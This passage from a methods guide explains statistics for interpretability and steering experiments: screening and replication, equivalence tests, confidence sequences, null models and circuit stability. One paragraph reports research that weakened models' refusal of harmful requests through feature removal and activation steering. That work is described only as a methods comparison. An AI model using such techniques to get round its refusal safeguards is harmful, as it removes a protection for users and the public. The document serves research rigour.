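Suppose the best of 60 useless configurations goes forward to a second stage of the same size as the screen, and we know the unsteered rate exactly. If we test it on the new prompts alone, it will appear significantly beneficial 2.5% of the time. If we pool the data from both stages and ignore the selection, it will appear so about a third of the time.

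*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) provides a real example. It simulated the evolution of foraging agents, some with brains wired like a fruit fly's and others with partly randomised wiring. In one of four environments, one kind of randomised wiring led the fly wiring by 0.26 fitness units after ten seeds, with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.029. In ten new preregistered seeds, the fly wiring led by 0.03, with a 90% interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Across all 20 seeds, the randomised wiring still led by 0.10, but the new seeds give the fairer estimate because the combined figure includes the ten seeds that first made the difference look interesting.

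Statistical methods that account for the selection can validly combine data from both stages, but the gain would be small in the invented example. If the second stage uses 100 prompts with ten generations each, the 40 screening answers would contribute only about 6% of the information about a configuration's effect.

### How many configurations to promote

Suppose one of the 60 configurations truly adds 10 points to the rate of good answers and the other 59 have no effect. The researcher ranks all 60 by their scores on 40 prompts. Noise in the shared unsteered baseline does not affect the ranking, so the relevant standard error is that of each configuration's own score, 7.9 points.

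The third-best of the 59 useless configurations appears to add about 13 points on average. The configuration with a real effect has to beat that to reach the top three, and does so about one time in three. The tenth-best useless configuration appears to add only about 8 points, so the one with a real effect reaches the top ten about six times in ten.

In the second stage, she uses 100 fresh prompts with ten generations each, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points by the variance formula. If she tests three configurations, an estimate must reach 7.2 points to pass Holm's strictest step, and it will do so 83% of the time when the true effect is 10 points. If she tests ten configurations, the threshold rises to 8.4 points and the power falls to 70%.

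| Prompts in the screen | Configurations promoted | Chance of promoting the real one | Power in the second stage | Overall chance of success | Total generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 34% | 83% | 28% | 6,400 |
| 40 | 10 | 61% | 70% | 43% | 13,400 |
| 160 | 3 | 79% | 83% | 65% | 13,600 |
| 400 | 3 | 99% | 83% | 81% | 28,000 |

The totals include 1,000 unsteered generations in the second stage, which all the promoted configurations share.

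With the original screen, promoting ten configurations instead of three raises the overall chance of success from 28% to 43% but doubles the amount of evaluation. With almost the same amount, she could screen on 160 prompts and promote only three, which would succeed 65% of the time. Enlarging the second stage would help much less. Doubling it to 200 prompts raises its power for three configurations to 99%, but overall success rises only to 33% because the screen has usually already discarded the real effect.

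These figures assume that the configurations' errors are independent. If the shared prompts gave the errors a correlation of 0.5, differences between configurations would be less noisy, and the one with a real effect would reach the top three about half the time. The researcher would also have a better chance if several neighbouring layers worked, since she would need to promote only one of them.

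When she screens the 60 configurations on 40 prompts and promotes three, she misses a real 10-point effect 72% of the time. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that none of the configurations works.

### Two-stage studies in practice

Published two-stage studies differ in what the second stage retests. In *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026) studied networks that process graphs, such as molecular structures. Their screening stage used 1,890 runs across 14 datasets, with one seed per run and a reduced training budget. For each dataset, they then trained the best configuration of each of two network types with the full budget and five seeds. A third type used the settings chosen for one of the other two. None of the selected networks matched the strongest published model on any dataset.

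That second stage tested the selected networks, but the paper's general design advice comes mostly from the screen. For example, removing dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, improved the average score on all 14 datasets, so Fiorini and colleagues conclude that dropout is harmful. The evidence is better than a single-seed run might suggest, because each dataset's score averages many runs and the tests treat the dataset as the unit of analysis. But the researchers did not repeat the comparison with new seeds or full training.

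In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) varied five training settings of small language models and then retested their effects. The study used 16 combinations of settings, so that each run helped to estimate all five effects. In a two-minute screen with one seed, starting to lower the learning rate earlier seemed to worsen the model's prediction error by 0.045 bits per byte. With five seeds and five minutes of training, the estimate was 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.009 to 0.020.

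The paper concludes that the earlier learning-rate effect did not replicate, but the new runs differed in training time as well as in the number of seeds. When training time increased from two minutes to five, the effect of batch size fell to 44% of its earlier value. If the learning-rate effect had shrunk by the same proportion, it would be about 0.020, which is at the upper limit of the new interval. Longer training could therefore explain part of its disappearance. Finding out how much of the original effect was due to chance would require repeating the two-minute runs with new seeds.

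A second stage can also confirm that one trained system works even though the method that produced it fails. In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained programs on GuanDan, a four-player card game, by having them play against themselves. They added a training signal based on how much each round changed a team's predicted chance of winning the match. Programs then played pairs of matches with the teams swapped. A program's score was the share of pairs in which it won both matches minus the share in which it lost both.

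Across five training seeds, the better of two versions of the signal improved the score by an average of 0.034 (interval −0.080 to 0.147). Zou and colleagues then froze one program trained with this signal and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of matches. It beat the matching program without the signal by 0.143 (interval 0.103 to 0.183). But the signal did not help in any of five new preregistered seeds, where its average effect was −0.056 (interval −0.083 to −0.030).

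The pooled effect over all ten seeds was −0.030, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.025. This is lower than the two batches' average of −0.011. The pooled figure may use a later head-to-head comparison of the first five pairs of programs, in which the average effect was −0.006. The preregistration made the new seeds the primary evidence and pooling a secondary analysis, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on this discrepancy.

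A single steering vector can likewise pass such a test even if the method of fitting it is unreliable.

### When a result counts as replicated

Xu and Chen defined replication before seeing the results. They split their data into search, replication and final test sets. A verdict on the test set counted as "replicated" if the replication set gave the same verdict, "not replicated" if it gave the opposite one and "inconclusive" otherwise. In the first study, 30 of 31 main verdicts on the harnesses replicated and one was inconclusive. These included verdicts of "no gain", so the count measures the consistency of the findings rather than the number of real improvements.

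The third category is needed because a second stage with 50% power misses half of all real effects, and it would be wrong to count those misses as failed replications. Accepting any estimate in the same direction would be too lenient, because a configuration with no effect passes that test half the time.

Replication also can't reveal an error that both stages share. In the project that led to Xu and Chen's studies, a search found a harness that seemed better, and its gain replicated on new data. But the software had been sending the model the correct answer to every question as an earlier turn in the conversation. The researchers later introduced defects into their evaluation software deliberately, and in 9 of 20 usable cases the resulting distortion reappeared in the replication.

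In another experiment, two harnesses for a 14-billion-parameter model beat the starting configuration by 34 points on the test data and by at least 30 on the replication data. The harnesses were 54.0% and 54.5% accurate, but always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 53.9%. Before freezing the plan, a researcher should therefore read some of the exact inputs and outputs and compare the scores with a trivial baseline.

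### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result does not show that an intervention has no effect. Suppose the second stage gives an estimate of 1 point with a standard error of 3. The 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 6.9 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a useful one.

To claim that the effect is negligible, the researcher sets a margin *δ* in advance, usually the smallest effect of interest. She tests two null hypotheses, that the effect is at least *δ* and that it is at most −*δ*, each at the 5% level. If she rejects both, she can conclude that the effect lies between −*δ* and *δ*. In practice, she checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies in that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided and leaves 5% in its tail. The true effect can't be both above *δ* and below −*δ*, so the chance of wrongly calling it negligible is still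 at most 5%.

Claims of equivalence need a lot of data. With a standard error of 3 points, the 90% interval extends 4.9 points in each direction, so it fits inside a margin of 5 points only if the estimate is almost exactly zero. A researcher would need about 310 prompts with ten generations each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero. An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible, for instance if a very large study gives an interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

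Park used an equivalence margin of 0.10 fitness units. Averaged over the four environments, the fly wiring differed from one kind of randomised wiring by 0.002, with a 90% interval from −0.026 to 0.045. For another kind, the difference was −0.074, with an interval from −0.096 to 0.002. Both intervals fit inside the margin, but the second would not fit inside a margin of 0.075, and Park calls that result marginal. Park chose the margin after seeing the first experiment but before calculating any equivalence interval, which is weaker protection than choosing it before seeing any data. The claim of equivalence covers only the average, because the differences within single environments were less certain and sometimes larger.

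A one-sided version, the non-inferiority test, checks only that something is not meaningfully worse. Xu and Chen used it with a margin of 5 points to compare more elaborate harnesses with a simple setting in which the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched off. The simple setting passed if the confidence interval for its accuracy minus the harness's was entirely above −5 points, and failed if the interval was entirely below −5. Any other result was inconclusive. Compared with a harness that first let the model reason and then retried if it ran out of tokens, the simple setting passed in seven of nine combinations of model and task and failed in two. The same test could show that a steering vector against sycophancy reduces accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than, say, 2 points.

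An interval that is too narrow makes it too easy to claim equivalence or non-inferiority. Pseudoreplication can therefore produce false claims of no effect as well as false claims of an effect.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the researcher plans to use 1,000 prompts but checks the p-value after every 200 and stops as soon as it is below 0.05. If the vector has no effect, these five checks give her about a 14% chance of a false positive. The chance would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each check includes the earlier data, so the results are correlated. If she could keep collecting data and checking forever, she would eventually get a significant result even with a useless vector.

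Optional stopping also inflates the estimated effect. A researcher who stops once the result is significant is most likely to stop just after a run of answers that favor the intervention by chance, so effects that reach significance early tend to be overstated.

She can avoid the problem by fixing the number of prompts and testing once at the end. If she wants the option to stop early, she can plan a few looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. If she wants to check at any time, she can use a confidence sequence.

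### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence provides an interval after every observation. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results as often as she likes and stop at any time. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity framework applies this method to interventions. Each trial draws an input and an intervention at random from stated populations and gives a score between 0 and 1. The aim is to estimate the average score.

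For a number of trials *n* fixed in advance, the framework offers an interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. Here *δ* is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval, and ln is the natural logarithm:

half-width = √[ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*)]

The simplest confidence sequence uses the same formula but divides the error rate among all possible stopping points. After *n* trials, it replaces *δ* with:

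*δₙ* = 6*δ* / (π²*n*²)

The sum of 1/*n*² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so these smaller error rates add up to exactly *δ*. As in Bonferroni's correction, the chance that at least one interval in the sequence misses the true value is at most this sum, which is 5%.

The table shows the half-widths in percentage points. The first column of results gives the ordinary interval for a rate near 50%.

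| Trials | Ordinary 95% interval | Fixed-size Hoeffding interval | Simple confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

At 1,000 trials, being able to stop at any time more than doubles the half-width, from 4.3 to 9.5 points. A paired difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the half-width again, to 19 points. The simple sequence is therefore too wide to be much use for most steering effects.

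### Betting sequences

A betting sequence can be much narrower because it uses the observed variation in the scores. For every possible average *m*, it imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that *m* is wrong. After each trial with score *B*, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by:

1 + λ(*B* − *m*)

The bet λ depends only on earlier trials. If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. For a 95% sequence, the interval contains every value of *m* against which the gambler has not yet turned 1 unit into 20.

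Asiaee tested the method on a small image classifier and compressed versions of it, asking how many trials it takes to show that a compressed version agrees with the original at least 90% of the time. Each agreement is evidence against a disagreement rate of 10% and, with the largest permitted bet of one half, increases the gambler's wealth by 5%. If the two networks always agree, the wealth passes 20 after 62 trials at that bet. The actual procedure starts with smaller bets and takes 64 trials, while the simple sequence takes 889.

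| Test | Estimated score | Threshold | Trials, simple sequence | Trials, betting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with half its hidden units removed | 99.0% | 90% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Classifier with hidden units merged | 98.4% | 90% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Classifier with hidden units merged | 98.4% | 95% | 9,849 | 342 |
| GPT-2, 13 attention heads | 97.2% | 90% | 1,875 | 102 |
| GPT-2, 13 attention heads | 97.2% | 95% | More than 2,000 | 357 |

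The GPT-2 rows give the recovery score on the Mary and John activation-patching task after the researcher restores a set of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Restoring only 3 heads gave a score of 96.4%, and the betting sequence needed 110 trials to show that the score was above 90%. After 2,000 trials, the half-width was about 7 points for the simple sequence and 0.5 points for the betting sequence.

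Asiaee puts the saving at 10- to 30-fold. That figure comes from a comparison with the simple sequence, which is very cautious, on scores that were mostly close to 100% and varied little. In the invented example, about half the answers are good, so the scores vary about as much as yes/no scores can and the saving would be smaller. But betting still helped in a paired comparison of two compressed classifiers whose agreement with the original was only slightly above 50%. The estimated difference was 3.3 points, with a half-width of 6.7 for the simple sequence and 1.6 for betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

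To check the guarantee, Asiaee ran 500 simulations for each of several set-ups. In the most demanding one, Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 trials and stopped as soon as it excluded a particular value. The simple sequence contained the true value in every run. The betting sequence contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up and the confidence level, and Asiaee reports that this always met the stated confidence level.

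### Adaptive sampling and its limits

A researcher who finds a weakness may want to run more trials of the same kind. A plain average would then over-represent failures. In Asiaee's framework, she draws each intervention from a mixture of the original population and one that concentrates on likely failures. She then multiplies each score by a weight:

weight = probability of this intervention in the original population / its probability in the mixture

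If a share α of the mixture comes from the failure-focused population, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). The weighted average still estimates the original effect, even if the researcher updates the failure-focused population as results arrive.

In the experiments, however, this did not clearly save trials. For a compressed classifier that agreed with the original about 92% of the time, ordinary random sampling needed a median of 1,217 trials to show agreement above 90%, while the two adaptive methods needed 1,708 and 3,800. To show that a poor classifier was below 70%, random sampling needed a median of 88 trials, and the adaptive methods needed 201 and 118. These medians come from only five seeds each, but they give little reason to use adaptive sampling unless the aim is to collect examples of failure.

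Confidence sequences solve the problem of repeated looks, but the researcher still has to count only one trial per prompt and correct for selecting among configurations. For the selection, Asiaee suggests dividing *δ* by the number of candidates. At 1,000 trials, correcting for 60 configurations this way widens the simple sequence from 9.5 to only 10.5 points. He also suggests dropping clearly inferior candidates during the search and using the remaining trials for the others. That could make a larger screen more practical, although his experiments do not test it.

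### Reporting checklist

Asiaee's own checklist asks for the populations of inputs and interventions, the score, a confidence sequence, details of any adaptive sampling and either a correction for multiple comparisons or a warning that the intervals are optimistic. For a two-stage study of an intervention, a fuller report would include:

- the exact claim, the population of prompts it covers and the unit of analysis
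- everything the researchers tried in the screen, including layers, strengths, metrics, judges and grading prompts, and the rule for promoting configurations
- the frozen plan with its date, and every later departure from it
- the numbers of prompts, prompt families, generations, fitted vectors and training seeds in the second stage, and which of them were new
- the second-stage effect of every promoted configuration, including the failures, with an interval that respects the unit of analysis
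- the family of tests, with both unadjusted and adjusted p-values
- the smallest effect of interest, and whether the interval shows an effect, shows equivalence or is inconclusive
- the planned sample size, the stopping rule and the number of times anyone looked at the results before the end

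## Null models and control interventions

Most of the tests so far compare a model with and without an intervention. Suppose the researcher in the invented example tests her best configuration on 1,000 fresh prompts with ten generations each, and it raises the rate of good answers by 10 percentage points. The standard error is about 1 point, so the p-value is far below one in a billion. Chance can't explain the improvement, but she still doesn't know whether it has anything to do with sycophancy.

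Almost any large change to a model's activations alters its answers. Adding a random vector might make the answers vaguer and so less likely to endorse the user's mistake, and the judge would then mark more of them as good. With enough prompts, even a slight change of this kind is statistically significant. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) reports that removing 1,600 randomly chosen autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B reduced its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 70% to 38%. A test against the unmodified model would have shown a large effect, even though the features were not chosen for any connection with mathematics.

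A more useful null hypothesis is that the intervention has no larger effect than a comparable one without the claimed content. Testing this requires a null model, a system or intervention that lacks the claimed mechanism but goes through the same pipeline.

### The dead salmon and the random network

Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to follow the task. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) explains that a typical scan contains 130,000 voxels, or small cubes of tissue, and that researchers often tested them without correcting for multiple comparisons. At a threshold of 0.001, testing 130,000 voxels with no real signal would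 give 130 false positives on average. A reanalysis that guarded against chance findings showed no active regions, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model that converts text into activations but doesn't write. They gave all its weights random values, so the network had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. For each layer, they calculated the main directions in which the sentences' average activations varied. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, with p-values below 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after a correction.

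A probe trained to predict sentiment from the random network's activations also did better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple comparisons wouldn't remove this result, because the activations do contain information that predicts sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "wonderful" and which with "awful". A probe's success is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything about sentiment.

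### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four failure modes. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure mode | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A vector seems to work because of one lucky set of prompts | Repeats, confidence intervals and corrections |
| Misspecification | A behaviour depends on several directions, so even the best single direction predicts it poorly | Reporting the remaining error and allowing more complex explanations |
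| Non-identifiability | Two different circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well | More varied interventions, or reporting both circuits |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, and the researcher claims that the model uses it | Null models, and measuring what the claim is about |

Repeats and corrections address only estimation error. More data of the same kind can't resolve non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the data equally well. If two components each carry the answer on their own, a circuit containing either one reproduces the behaviour, and ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other still carries the answer. The researcher would have to ablate both together to discover that they matter.

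Researchers can still test the weaker claim that some set of at most a given number of attention heads is enough for a task, even if other such sets exist. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 220 of 223 such claims in seven language models, using a test that limits the chance of confirming a false claim to 5%.

### A randomisation test

To compare a finding with null models, Méloux and colleagues propose this procedure:

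1. Run the interpretability method on the real model and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Build *B* null models, for instance by giving the same architecture new random weights each time.
3. Run the whole method on every null model, including any fitting, and record the same score.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

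If the real model were another random network, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would then be at most 5%, however many null models there are. But *B* limits how small the p-value can be, as the number of random draws does in the sign-flip test. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. Extra draws take more compute here, because each one requires a new run of the method.

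Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 null models each. They first trained probes to predict sentiment from the activations of the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on random networks. Later layers showed an upward trend, so this is only weak evidence that training added nothing.

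Only the middle layers let the probes predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, better than the random networks did. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from word identity, which random layers preserve.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model, Pythia-160M. The null models kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better. By the final layers, the trained model's advantage over the null models was about 25 times their standard deviation. This is overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the difference can still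 be modest because random networks vary so little. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have attributed geographical information to the layers when it was already in the embeddings.

Méloux and colleagues cite *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and others, 2024) as the closest forerunner of this approach. That paper added hypothesis tests to the usual measures of how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour.

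### Controls for steering and feature edits

A network with random weights is a poor control for steering, because it writes nonsense with or without the vector. The researcher should instead keep the trained model and change the intervention.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Draw random numbers and rescale the vector to the same length as the steering vector | Any push of this size has the effect |
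| Unrelated features | Choose features that are active on ordinary text but not connected with the behaviour | Any push along directions the model uses has the effect |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the two answers in a random half of the training pairs, then refit the vector | The topic of the training pairs or the fitting method produces the effect |

Random directions are the easiest to make, but they may disturb the model too little to be a fair comparison, because most of them lie far from the directions in which real activations vary. A vector fitted on shuffled labels comes from real activations. Shuffling swaps the answers in about half the pairs, which reverses the sign of those pairs' differences, so the differences mostly cancel when averaged. With 250 pairs, the average is typically only about a sixteenth as long as a single difference, and the researcher has to rescale it to the length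 of the original vector. This control can't reveal a confounder that always accompanies the behaviour. If the flattering answer is option A in every pair, shuffling removes the preference for A along with the flattery, so the researcher also needs a set of pairs in which the flattering answer is A half the time and B half the time.

One random direction is a single observation. In the invented example, the researcher could test 99 random directions at the same layer and strength as her vector, on the same prompts and with the same number of generations. If three of them raise the rate of good answers by at least 10 points, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. This is much weaker evidence than the comparison with no intervention gave, where the p-value was less than one in a billion.

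The researcher chose the layer and strength to suit her own vector, which gives it an advantage over random vectors. To claim that fitted vectors outperform random ones after a search, she needs to run a separate search over 60 configurations for each random draw. Even 19 draws, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05, would take 45,600 generations in the screen alone.

### Matched feature triples

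Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used both random directions and unrelated features as controls. They studied three features of Qwen3-1.7B, connected with philosophy of mind, statements that the model is only an AI, and wonder. Subtracting any one of them at moderate strength left ordinary tasks intact. When they subtracted all three, some answers kept their structure but contained invented codes. For example, a tomato soup recipe listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

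| Intervention | Answers with placeholder codes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The three chosen features | 7 of 72 | 4.8% to 18.7% |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 (0 of 72 for each set) | 0% to 1.1% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 0.1% to 0.5% |

The strength of the intervention alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the unrelated sets had nearly the same combined length as the chosen one and the random directions changed the size of the activations about as much. But the confidence intervals treat each answer as an observation, and a claim that these three features are special should treat each set as one. The chosen set ranks first of six, which gives a p-value of 1/6, or 0.17. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 unrelated sets. The comparison with random directions gives stronger evidence. A direction would need at least five flagged answers out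 of 48 to match the chosen set's rate, and all the random directions together produced only six, so at most one can have matched it. The p-value is therefore at most 2/51, or 0.04.

The outcome measure may also favour the chosen set, because the program that counted placeholders looks for patterns such as "Vc." followed by a number, which closely resemble that set's own output. On a general measure of broken text, such as endless repetition, the unrelated sets had failure rates from 8% to 54%, compared with 4% for the chosen set. Random directions also reduced the variety of words by about a third. Since the controls did considerable damage of other kinds, the results are evidence only that these features cause a distinctive kind of damage.

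### Matching the strength and the layer

Three directions added together make a larger intervention than one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that subtracting three features at a strength of 10 broke 5 of 24 answers to ordinary tasks, while subtracting one of them at the same strength broke none of 30. But the combined vector was 1.79 times as long. When they increased the strength of the single feature to match that length, it broke 3 of 24 answers, and the difference was no longer clear. Random directions of the same length broke none of 120.

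Luo and colleagues showed that matching interventions on total size may not be an adequate control. They compared removing sparse autoencoder features with steering along a dense direction, which is computed from the activations without an autoencoder. Both methods were meant to weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They measured the share of requests that the model answered coherently instead of refusing. Supporters of sparse features expect them to change behaviour with less disturbance to the rest of the model.

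In Gemma-2-9B, the sparse method initially seemed to have the larger effect for the same total change in activations, by 7 to 10 points depending on the size of the change. But the sparse method acted on one layer, while the dense method spread its change across every layer. When Luo and colleagues applied both at layer 20, the sparse method's effect was smaller by 3 to 29 points, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. The dense method's effect was still larger, by 1 to 20 points, when they restricted its direction to combinations of the same sparse features, although the smallest difference could be noise.

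For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, the sparse method had a large advantage over dense steering at every layer. This advantage may have the same explanation, but Luo and colleagues did not run the single-layer comparison on those models.

One control removed the same number of features, chosen at random, but didn't match the size of the change. In Gemma-2-27B, removing 1,600 chosen features changed the activations by 28% of their size and greatly reduced refusals. Removing 1,600 random features changed the activations by only 2% and had almost no effect on refusals. We therefore can't tell from this control whether refusals fell because of which features were removed or because the activations changed more.

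### A measured null for self-improvement

A control can also be a second evaluation of the same model, with no intervention. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied whether Qwen3-8B could learn to solve new problems by training on its own answers. They examined a statistic that counts a problem as newly solved if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeded at least once. When they ran the untrained model again, it "newly solved" 7 of 25 competition mathematics problems.

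This happens because a model can fail 128 times on a problem it is able to solve. If it has a 1 in 200 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, it will fail all 128 attempts about half the time. It has a 47% chance of at least one success in another 128 attempts.

| Model | Share of previously unsolved problems counted as newly solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, evaluated again | 18% overall, from 0% to 36% in single comparisons |
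| Trained on its own answers, filtered by majority vote | 17%, 19% and 36% in three training runs |
| Trained on its own answers, filtered by correctness | 32% |
| Trained on a stronger model's answers | 55% to 67% |

The gains from self-training all fall within the range for a model that had no training, although the statistic detects the effect of learning from a stronger model.

Xu and colleagues estimated the null rate from 11 evaluations of the untrained model, collected at the start of their experiments. Across the 110 ordered pairs of these evaluations, the null rate was 5.8%, higher than the 4.8% they had measured for one self-training run. In the first comparison alone, the null rate had seemed to be zero, because requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven false gains. They found that four evaluations were too few to estimate the null rate reliably, and that it took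 nine to stay within 2 percentage points of the figure from all 11. The 110 pairs contain much less information than 110 independent comparisons because they reuse the same 11 evaluations.

They solved this by pooling the 11 evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and testing each problem separately while controlling the false discovery rate. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, this test found no improvements. In three training runs with a stronger model's answers, it found improvements on 36, 37 and 33 of 60 problems. With majority-vote self-training, it found improvements on 19, 4 and 4 problems. Some self-training gains therefore seem real, but their number depends heavily on the training seed.

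### Testing the difference directly

Researchers often report that their intervention had a significant effect and the control did not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. Suppose each condition in the invented example has 100 prompts with ten generations each. The steering vector raises the rate of good answers by 7 points and one random vector raises it by 4, both with a standard error of 3. The p-values are 0.02 and 0.18, so only the steering vector has a significant effect, even though the two effects differ by just 3 points.

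The researcher should test that difference. Both effects use the same unsteered answers, which cancel:

(steered − unsteered) − (control − unsteered) = steered − control

She can therefore subtract the control score from the steered score on each prompt and apply the sign-flip test. If the vectors' true effects on individual prompts are unrelated, the standard error is about 3.6 points, the p-value is 0.41 and the 95% interval runs from −4 to 10. The data don't show whether the steering vector is better than the random one. For the same reason, Nadaf's results, which were significant for removing chosen directions and non-significant for removing random ones, don't alone test the difference between the two.

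Xu and colleagues directly compared self-training with learning from a stronger model in the first training run. The two methods gave different results on 21 of the 60 problems, and 19 of those favoured learning from the stronger model. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.0002.

The baselines don't cancel when the two effects come from different models or different sets of prompts. To test whether a vector works better on questions about politics than on questions about science, the researcher needs a difference of differences:

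(steered − unsteered on politics) − (steered − unsteered on science)

When two effects are measured on separate prompts, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two effects. If both groups are equally variable, detecting a 5-point difference between the effects takes twice as many prompts per group as detecting a single 5-point effect, or four times as many in total.

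Xu and colleagues used a regression to test whether learning from a stronger model helped more with the 22 problems that the original model almost never solved than with the others. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by a factor 6.8 times as large on those problems as on the others, with an interval from 3.5 to 13. For majority-vote self-training, the figure was 1.2, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.8. Only the first interval excludes 1, but that does not test whether the two methods differ in this extra benefit. A rough calculation from the published intervals supports a difference, putting the ratio of the two figures at 5.5, with an interval from about 2 to 16. With only 22 rarely solved problems, all these intervals are too narrow if the regression treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

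For a claim about a method of fitting vectors, each vector, fitted or random, is a unit of analysis. The researcher can calculate one average effect per vector and reassign the labels "fitted" and "random" in every possible way, keeping the group sizes the same. With five vectors of each kind there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With three of each there are 20 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

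## What happened when interpretability findings were re-estimated

A published effect may turn out smaller when researchers estimate it again. Two estimates can also differ because the data, the model or the analysis settings changed, without either being wrong. Other claims have no original estimate to compare with, because the study measured one thing and claimed another. Published effects are inflated only if they tend to shrink when researchers measure them again in the same way. Most of the evidence from interpretability is instead about how results vary with the data, the model or the settings.

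### Circuits found in resampled data

A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. It is usually given as a list of edges, which are connections between components. Researchers typically find a circuit by estimating how much each edge matters on many prompts, combining the scores and keeping the most important edges. The published circuit is therefore an estimate from a sample of prompts.

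Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this estimate varies. They studied GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The three tasks were the Mary and John task, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a date with a later year. For each task, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets and repeated the whole search on every one. They then compared the resulting circuits in pairs:

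Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits with 20 edges each share about 14 edges at an index of 0.56 and about 18 at an index of 0.80.

| How the data changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

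The first two rows are hard to reconcile because new datasets should produce at least as much variation as bootstrap resamples, which are meant to imitate them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so a difference in dataset size may be a better explanation. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task.

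Part of the instability comes from the way the search selects edges. It either keeps an edge or drops it, so a small change in the scores can replace many edges close to the cutoff. In GPT-2, the exact effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce an error of that size to about 10% of the score, but that can still be enough to change which edges are kept.

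Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a starting point for discussion, calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8. The average bootstrap result in their study was well below 0.8, and the Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2.

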